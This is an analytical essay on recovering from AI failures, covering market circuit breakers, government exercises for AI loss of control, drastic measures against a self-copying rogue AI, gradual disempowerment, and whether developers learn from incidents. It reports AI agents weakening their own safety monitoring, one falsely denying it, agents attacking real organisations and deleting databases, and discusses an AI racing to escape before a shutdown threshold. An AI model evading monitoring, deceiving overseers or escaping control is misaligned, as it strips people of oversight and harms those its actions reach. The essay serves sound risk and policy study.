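American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that prices triggered a halt only once before 2020, and then four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

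Those four halts went well, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges stopped trading in all of more than 9,000 securities on time. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price swings then subsided. But staff at the main futures exchange still had to stop trading manually. They did so about a minute late, after hearing the news on a conference call, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The working group consisted of the exchanges, their industry regulator and trading firms, so it was partly judging its own system. It also could not observe how the market would have behaved without the halts.

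China's experience was much worse. Under a rule that took effect at the start of January 2016, a 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On 4 January, the index reached the 5% limit. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell before the second limit locked them in. The index reached that limit seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the following day, and its spokesman conceded that the rule had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

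*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how the prospect of a trading halt can help trigger one. Investors cannot sell during a halt, so some sell early as prices approach the threshold that triggers it, and prices have to fall further to attract buyers. This makes the halt more likely, which frightens more investors into selling. Economists call this the magnet effect. In data on American share-index futures from 2013 to 2020, price swings grew sharper and trading heavier as the market neared a threshold, which broadly matched the paper's model.

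By contrast, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds in March 2020. On all four days with halts, prices fell further after the halt but settled at different levels, short of the next threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. Four days are a small sample, but the disagreement may also reflect how the rules were designed. China set its thresholds low for such a volatile market and only two percentage points apart, and traders who acted too late had to go a whole day without trading.

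A stop for AI systems could create a similar rush. If companies expected a regulator to disconnect their agents at noon, some would have the agents hurry through a day's payments at 11:50. An AI trying to escape would have an even stronger reason to act before the threshold was reached. Setting the threshold well above ordinary fluctuations or keeping the halt short would reduce this problem, but a high threshold can miss a real emergency. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching the 10% threshold then in force.

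AI regulators would also have to build much of what the exchanges already have. The exchanges watch a single number that updates every second, and no comparable number exists for loss of control over AI. The exchanges have agreed in advance what level of their number stops trading and how trading restarts, and they test the system four times a year.

### What governments have practised

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which researchers and current and former officials played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading worldwide.

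The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation near Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was, and they could hardly do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But the players doubted that the government could shut down chosen systems on a large scale, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first.

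Officials in Europe had trouble even earlier in the process. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it.

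In RAND's 2025 study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* has since proposed a test with eight criteria and tried it on real incidents. This is a useful start, though the test would be harder to apply during a crisis than in hindsight.

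These exercises cover how people interpret a crisis and decide what to do. They do not test whether a shutdown order would work, whether engineers could find every copy of an AI, or how long hospitals and banks would take to reopen. For a large loss of control, those stages have been described but never tested. Colgan and colleagues found that the United States may lack the legal power to cut off a data centre quickly.

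Other plans are at a similar stage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The listing shows official concern, but not that anyone has rehearsed a response. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes combining emergency planning, testing and monitoring, which could hold a vulnerable society in "perennial suspension", short of losing control. This would suit a society that is permanently exposed, but someone would have to keep it working indefinitely.

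### An AI that has already spread worldwide

Recovery looks much less likely if an AI has copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assessed three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and none looked reliable.

One measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so well-built data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start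 of a war.

Shutting down the internet would be hard because it has many alternative routes, and even a partial shutdown would disrupt essential services. The remaining measure is to release another AI to hunt down the rogue one or to multiply and compete with it for computing power. No one has built such a tool, and people might lose control of it too.

Vermeer concludes that prevention is paramount because good countermeasures are lacking, whereas Gruetzemacher sees resilience as an especially practical way to reduce the danger. Their views are closer than they sound, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which make up much of Gruetzemacher's response plan. Local measures can work while an AI is in a few known places, so early detection matters a great deal. If an AI started in one data centre and doubled the number it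 occupied every day, it would be in 32 after five days and 1,024 after ten.

### Losing control without an emergency

All these plans start when someone recognises a failure. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure networks and economic disruption gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Each harm looks tolerable when it happens, so nobody declares an emergency.

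*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without a final shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply may lose out to its rivals, so even those who dislike the trend have reasons to go along with it.

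Dependence also lengthens recovery by removing the fallback. A hospital that has used AI for admissions for fifteen years may have no one left who can run them on paper. If the recovery time r in the overlap formula grows by 5% a year, it doubles in about 14 years and the risk roughly quadruples, even if failures become no larger or more frequent.

Gruetzemacher calls this process "slow capture" and classes it with accidents, for which the framework recommends circuit-breakers. Circuit-breakers suit slow capture poorly because they need a clear change to trip them, and gradual dependence may never produce one. If an AI system already runs a country's food distribution, switching it off could also cause an emergency.

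One reply is that people can set thresholds for dependence as well as for sudden failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, and recommends monitoring indicators so that people can act early. At the highest level on its scale, corrective measures no longer work. A regulator could, for example, require hospitals to admit patients without AI for one day a year, and step in if they coped worse than the year before. These trials would cost money every year to guard against a problem nobody could yet see, so governments would be tempted to relax the threshold whenever a hospital reached it.

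Another reply is that people can reverse their dependence on AI as long as they keep the power to do so. Voters can pass laws, companies can retrain staff, and ordinary outages can reveal which services people can no longer run by hand. This answers Kasirzadeh's scenario fairly well, because a society that refills its reserve after each small harm will be less weak when the large shock comes. It answers Kulveit and colleagues less well, because in their scenario every service might work perfectly while people lost influence over how it was run. No outage drill would detect that loss. Officials would have to track other measures, such as how much tax revenue still comes from people's work and how often people overrule AI systems' decisions.

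If no event marks the start of a loss, there is no recovery time to shorten. For gradual disempowerment, the useful work is therefore to preserve the means of recovery, which is a form of prevention.

### Which recovery times to measure

After each serious failure, an investigator should record when it began, when someone noticed it, when someone decided to act and when the damage stopped. The investigator should list the time between noticing and deciding separately, because the European officials lost time at that stage. The record should also give the dates when engineers confirmed that they had removed the cause and when essential services were working again.

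The last date to record is when the reserve was full again. A hospital may reopen within a week but need three months to replace its spare equipment and let exhausted staff take leave. If another failure occurs in the second month, the hospital has less spare equipment and fewer rested staff to handle it, so the recovery time in the overlap formula is three months.

Regulators should publish the average recovery time, because a median can hide the slow cases. If nine recoveries take two weeks each and a tenth takes a year, the median is two weeks but the average is seven. Using the median would then understate the risk of overlap more than tenfold.

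Existing measures of preparedness mostly count resources. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* suggests indicators such as the number of cybersecurity professionals, the stock of medical supplies and how widely organisations install security updates. When its developers tried it on Australia, they struggled to judge whether the results were good enough because they had no ideal level for comparison.

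Whether recovery is fast enough depends on how often failures arrive. If there are two serious failures a year and three overlapping at once would be fatal, recovery would have to take about six days on average to keep the yearly risk of a fatal overlap below 0.1%. With four failures a year, it would have to take two days.

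## Do survived failures make later ones less dangerous?

Organisations can learn from failures that hurt them, but they often learn little from near misses. For AI, it also matters whether lessons from today's systems will still apply to much more powerful ones, and nobody has measured that.

In the hopeful case, each survived failure reveals a fault, engineers fix it, and the next failure is less likely to be terminal. Suppose two serious failures occur a year and 1% of them are terminal at first. The repairs after each failure lower the terminal share by 10%, but developers also keep building stronger systems, which raises it by 15% a year. Two rounds of repairs lower the share by about 20% a year, so overall it falls by roughly 5% a year, and society has about a 67% chance of surviving indefinitely.

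If only half the benefit of each repair carries over to the stronger systems, the repairs lower the terminal share by just 10% a year and the danger grows. A terminal failure then becomes more likely than not within about 20 years. In general, the danger shrinks only if

λδτ > g

where δ is the proportional cut in the terminal share from one failure's repairs, τ is the fraction of that cut that carries over to later systems, and g is the yearly rate at which growing AI capability pushes the terminal share up. In this example, τ has to be above 75%.

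### What rocket makers learned from failed launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined whether the companies and space agencies that launch rockets learn from experience, in a field where failures are fairly common and hard to hide. Their 2010 study covered more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a launch failing varied with the organisation's record.

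According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had had failures were less likely to fail in future than those with none on record. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held for five years, 56% of the knowledge from a failure would remain, compared with less than 1% from a success.

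The standard regression, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures, may have exaggerated the learning. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tried it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of what had happened before. It still produced statistically significant evidence of learning from failure. Between one failure and the next, the total of successes climbs while the total of failures stays the same, so each failure comes when the success count for that stretch is highest. The regression therefore links past successes to a higher chance of failure. Because the simulated failure rate never changes, the regression has to offset that link by associating past failures with a lower chance of failure.

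Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this approach, but they did not reanalyse the launch data. They accept that extra controls can reduce the problem. They also propose a better test, which looks at how one outcome affects the next few attempts. When they applied it to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

The launch industry's overall record is discouraging too. Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, put the failure rate for orbital launches above 5% and report no significant improvement in fifty years. Individual organisations may still have learned a lot, because new companies with untested rockets keep joining the industry and could be keeping the overall rate high. But AI has the same problem with new systems, since developers replace their models every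 few months.

### Why near misses teach so little

Nobody can learn from a terminal failure, so people would have to use smaller failures and near misses to learn how to prevent one. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. A few months later, foam struck the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. This time investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes Desai's explanation that the responses differed because people considered the Atlantis flight a success.

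Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this reaction on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

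People can learn from a near miss if they recognize the danger. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that between 1990 and 2007, airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. An AI agent finding a security gap and doing nothing harmful with it would probably be a near miss without a clear warning.

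### How much carries over to stronger AI

Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith, who write about AI alignment, stress how much people can learn before any AI is strong enough to take over. Christiano expects researchers to get plenty of feedback from experiments and trial and error. Marks argues that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers chances to catch them and improve alignment methods. Carlsmith adds that developers might even catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that.

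Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn from weaker systems. One of his defenders suggests that the question is whether they will learn enough, and compares the argument to a conversation between two artists about the rent. One asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover it, and the other complains that she is ignoring that selling paintings brings in money, though she already knows this and is asking how many they will sell.

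The two sides disagree mainly about τ, especially its value for the first systems that could prevent a second attempt. Yudkowsky and his defenders expect it to be low for those systems because they think many of the hardest problems will appear only at that point. It could even be negative if experience makes people confident in a wrong answer, as Yudkowsky thinks happened to the French generals who relied on the lessons of the First World War.

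τ probably varies a great deal from one lesson to another. A delay before deletion works on any agent that can't bypass it, whatever the agent's goals. A training method that stops one model from lying may fail on a later model that is better at hiding its lies. Barriers can also stop working as models improve, as AISI found when OpenAI's newer models broke into a network that an older one had never beaten. Fixes are therefore more likely to last if they do not rely on the AI having good intentions or overlooking a weakness.

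### The doomed climber

Postponing a failure could also make it worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she could die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk.

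The first premise is that a safety failure is certain to occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a safety failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They doubt the optimists' reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Using AIs as guards would not solve the problem, because the balance between guards and threats would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more harm the later it came.

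If the yearly chance of such a failure stays constant forever, one will eventually happen. If the chance falls fast enough, or people stop building stronger systems, one may never happen, and safety measures can then prevent some failures altogether as well as postpone others. Suppose a failure now would kill 10,000 people and one in ten years would kill a million. Measures that delay the failure until then reduce expected deaths only if they also have more than a 99% chance of preventing it altogether. If the later failure were only twice as deadly, a chance of just over 50% would be enough.

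The second premise is that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go overall. Cappelen and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. They reply that AI is less predictable, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one.

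The premise also fails if people get better at limiting damage as AI gets stronger. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, but they doubt that it can keep up with the most powerful systems. They add that mitigation might spread failures out over time, which can raise the average harm. If harm grows with the square of the years elapsed, a failure after ten years does 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to come after five years or fifteen does 125 on average. But they concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them, and could be a great idea even if the climber gets higher.

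Once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, more power can't raise the death toll, and each year the catastrophe is delayed gives people another year of life. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI could do worse than kill everyone, such as by torturing people forever.

The third premise is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. This is plausible for measures that make AI more useful or more trusted, since a product that seems safe attracts investment in stronger versions, but it is false for a ban that keeps developers from building those versions. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

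The fourth premise is that people should not do what they expect to make things worse. Some moral philosophers would make exceptions, such as for keeping promises, but rejecting this premise would be a desperate way to avoid the conclusion.

The argument is therefore strongest against measures that hide or remove small failures while developers keep building stronger systems that would do just as much harm if they failed. It doesn't count against safety in general. The learning formula gives another reason to worry about hiding or removing small failures. In the opening example, if every lesson carried over and engineers learned only from failures, halving the number of failures would halve the yearly repairs, and the terminal share would rise by 5% a year instead of falling by 5%.

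Cappelen and colleagues are not much reassured by the possibility of learning from failures. They argue that if giving the climber chalk is wrong once, it is wrong on every later climb too. This assumes that later climbs are as dangerous as the first, but learning might make them less dangerous.

### Small fires and large ones

Putting out small forest fires may already have made the remaining ones more severe. According to *The fire suppression bias*, the US Forest Service puts out nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the 1% that escape account for 98% of the area burned.

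Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions, varying only the firefighting (*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*). Under the most aggressive suppression, the share of each fire that burned severely was on average more than twice as high as with no suppression. The rise in average severity was equivalent to about a century of fuel build-up.

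Part of the reason is selection. Firefighters can easily put out mild fires, so the ones that keep burning are mostly extreme. This raises the average severity of the remaining fires without making any fire worse, just as better testing can raise the share of AI failures that are terminal by removing the recoverable ones. Suppression also lets dead wood and brush accumulate, which does make later fires harder to stop.

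Suppression still reduced the total area burned in the simulation. When Kreider and colleagues concentrated suppression on the intense fires and let more of the mild ones burn, the proportion of the burned area that burned severely was about 15% to 17% lower than with no suppression.

Evidence from real forests is less clear. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* calculated how long severe fire would take to burn an area equal to all the groves. It would take 680 years at the rate from 1910 to 2024, compared with 232 to 473 years at the rates estimated for the period before suppression, so severe fire has become rarer there. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, a review, says that researchers have seldom monitored the long-term effects of suppression and describes those effects as undetermined.

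The comparison with forest fires does not hold for AI, because AI failures do not use up any fuel. A small fire burns dead wood whether or not anyone learns from it, but a deleted database makes later failures milder only if someone finds and fixes the fault. The danger from AI also grows mainly because developers build stronger systems, which they could stop doing. They can learn many of the same lessons without the harm by attacking their own systems in isolated tests, much as foresters start planned fires on calm days. Developers do not need to let real failures happen to learn from them, though a company with few investigators might reasonably concentrate on preventing severe ones, as foresters do.

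### When protection invites risk

People who feel protected may take more risks. If a measure divides the terminal share by k but leads people to behave in ways that multiply the frequency by m, the yearly rate of terminal failures changes from λq to

mλ × q/k

The measure does more harm than good if m is greater than k. Suppose good backups cut the chance that a database deletion destroys a company from 10% to 1%, so k is 10. Suppose the company then gives its agents wider access. If deletions become five times as frequent (m is 5), the danger to the company still halves, but its staff have five times as many deletions to repair. If they become twenty times as frequent (m is 20), the danger doubles.

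The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that safety measures encourage risk-taking. In 1975 he concluded that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers took more risks and the additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. Later evidence has mostly been more favorable to safety rules. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more.

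Sweden's roads easily passed the break-even test. The number of injury crashes would have had to more than double to cancel the fall in deaths per crash between 2000 and 2010, and it hardly changed. But drivers sometimes take more risks when they can feel the added protection. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully than drivers of cars without them, and had about as many accidents.

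Bankers who expect a rescue have more to gain from taking risks, because they can keep the profits while taxpayers cover some of the losses. Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter (2012) studied German banks from 1995 to 2006 and used regional politics to separate the effect of expecting a rescue from other causes of risk. A two-standard-deviation increase in the expectation of a rescue raised a bank's chance of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. That makes m about 1.4, so rescues would have to cut the harm from each distressed bank by about 30% to break even. A rescue that prevents a general panic could easily do that.

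Competitors may also take the extra risk. In a 2011 study of banks in rich countries, Reint Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found no evidence that government guarantees made protected banks take more risks, except for publicly owned ones. But the guarantees strongly increased risk-taking by the protected banks' competitors. An AI company with excellent containment might similarly lead its rivals to release agents faster without comparable containment.

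These cases suggest that protection is most likely to backfire when people notice it, profit from the extra risk and can pass the losses to others. All three conditions can hold for AI companies. Regulators could measure m by counting failures, but k would be harder to measure. Although a company can test its backups, nobody can run a trial to see whether a new safeguard has halved the share of failures that end in extinction.

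### Whether AI developers learn

Developers fix faults that embarrass them, as Replit and Railway did after database deletions on their platforms. But Replit's fix did not protect Railway's customers, and one of them, PocketOS, lost its database nine months after the Replit incident.

Late discovery also keeps developers from learning from one another. The Medicare breach happened 39 days before AISI discovered its own agents' attacks on real organisations, but AISI could not have learned from it because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

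By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. There may be fewer later cases because OpenAI's fixes were working, or because it had not yet found the recent ones, just as it missed the Medicare breach for weeks. The count cannot show a trend without the number of agent runs in each month.

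On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company had no satisfying explanation. This is a serious problem for the hopeful case, because a developer that can't explain why an agent did something can block that action and still leave the cause in place. When a rocket explodes, by contrast, investigators can often trace the cause to a particular part.

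New laws will make developers report some failures sooner. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. A 72-hour deadline for telling the agency would have cut that delay by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and companies that seldom look for incidents will have few to report.

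California's definition also leaves out most near misses. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, but the monitoring cases might have. The state will report on incidents once a year in anonymised, combined form, which may not give other developers enough detail to fix the same fault.

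Blame can discourage reporting too. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. AI developers could have a similar arrangement.

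### What repeat failures would show

To find out whether developers learn from failures, investigators need to know how often the same fault causes another failure after someone has fixed it. A shared register should record the cause of each failure and near miss, the model involved, the date of the fix and who heard about it. It should also record how many tasks agents completed, so that investigators can calculate the rate of repeat failures.

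The most useful comparison would be between generations of models. Suppose a fix cuts repeat failures by 80% on the model that failed, but only by 40% on its successor. Half the benefit has carried over, so τ for that fix is about 0.5. Comparing developers that heard about the failure with those that did not would show whether sharing reports helps. Investigators should look at the next few attempts, as Bennett and Snyder do, because running totals could show learning where none exists.

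Testing whether a fix worked takes more data than anyone has published. To have a good chance of detecting that a fix had halved the rate of one kind of failure, investigators would need about 50 cases before the fix and 25 in an equal number of tasks after it. OpenAI's 19 cases cover several kinds of misbehaviour. Serious failures are too rare to provide enough cases, so most of the evidence would have to come from near misses.

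The register could show whether τ stays high or falls as models become more capable, though it could not directly measure τ for the first AI able to prevent a second attempt. Christiano's optimism would look more reasonable if fixes kept most of their benefit through several large jumps in ability, including on models with information about how earlier ones had been caught. If each jump made more of the old fixes useless, developers would have good reason to stop before the next one.
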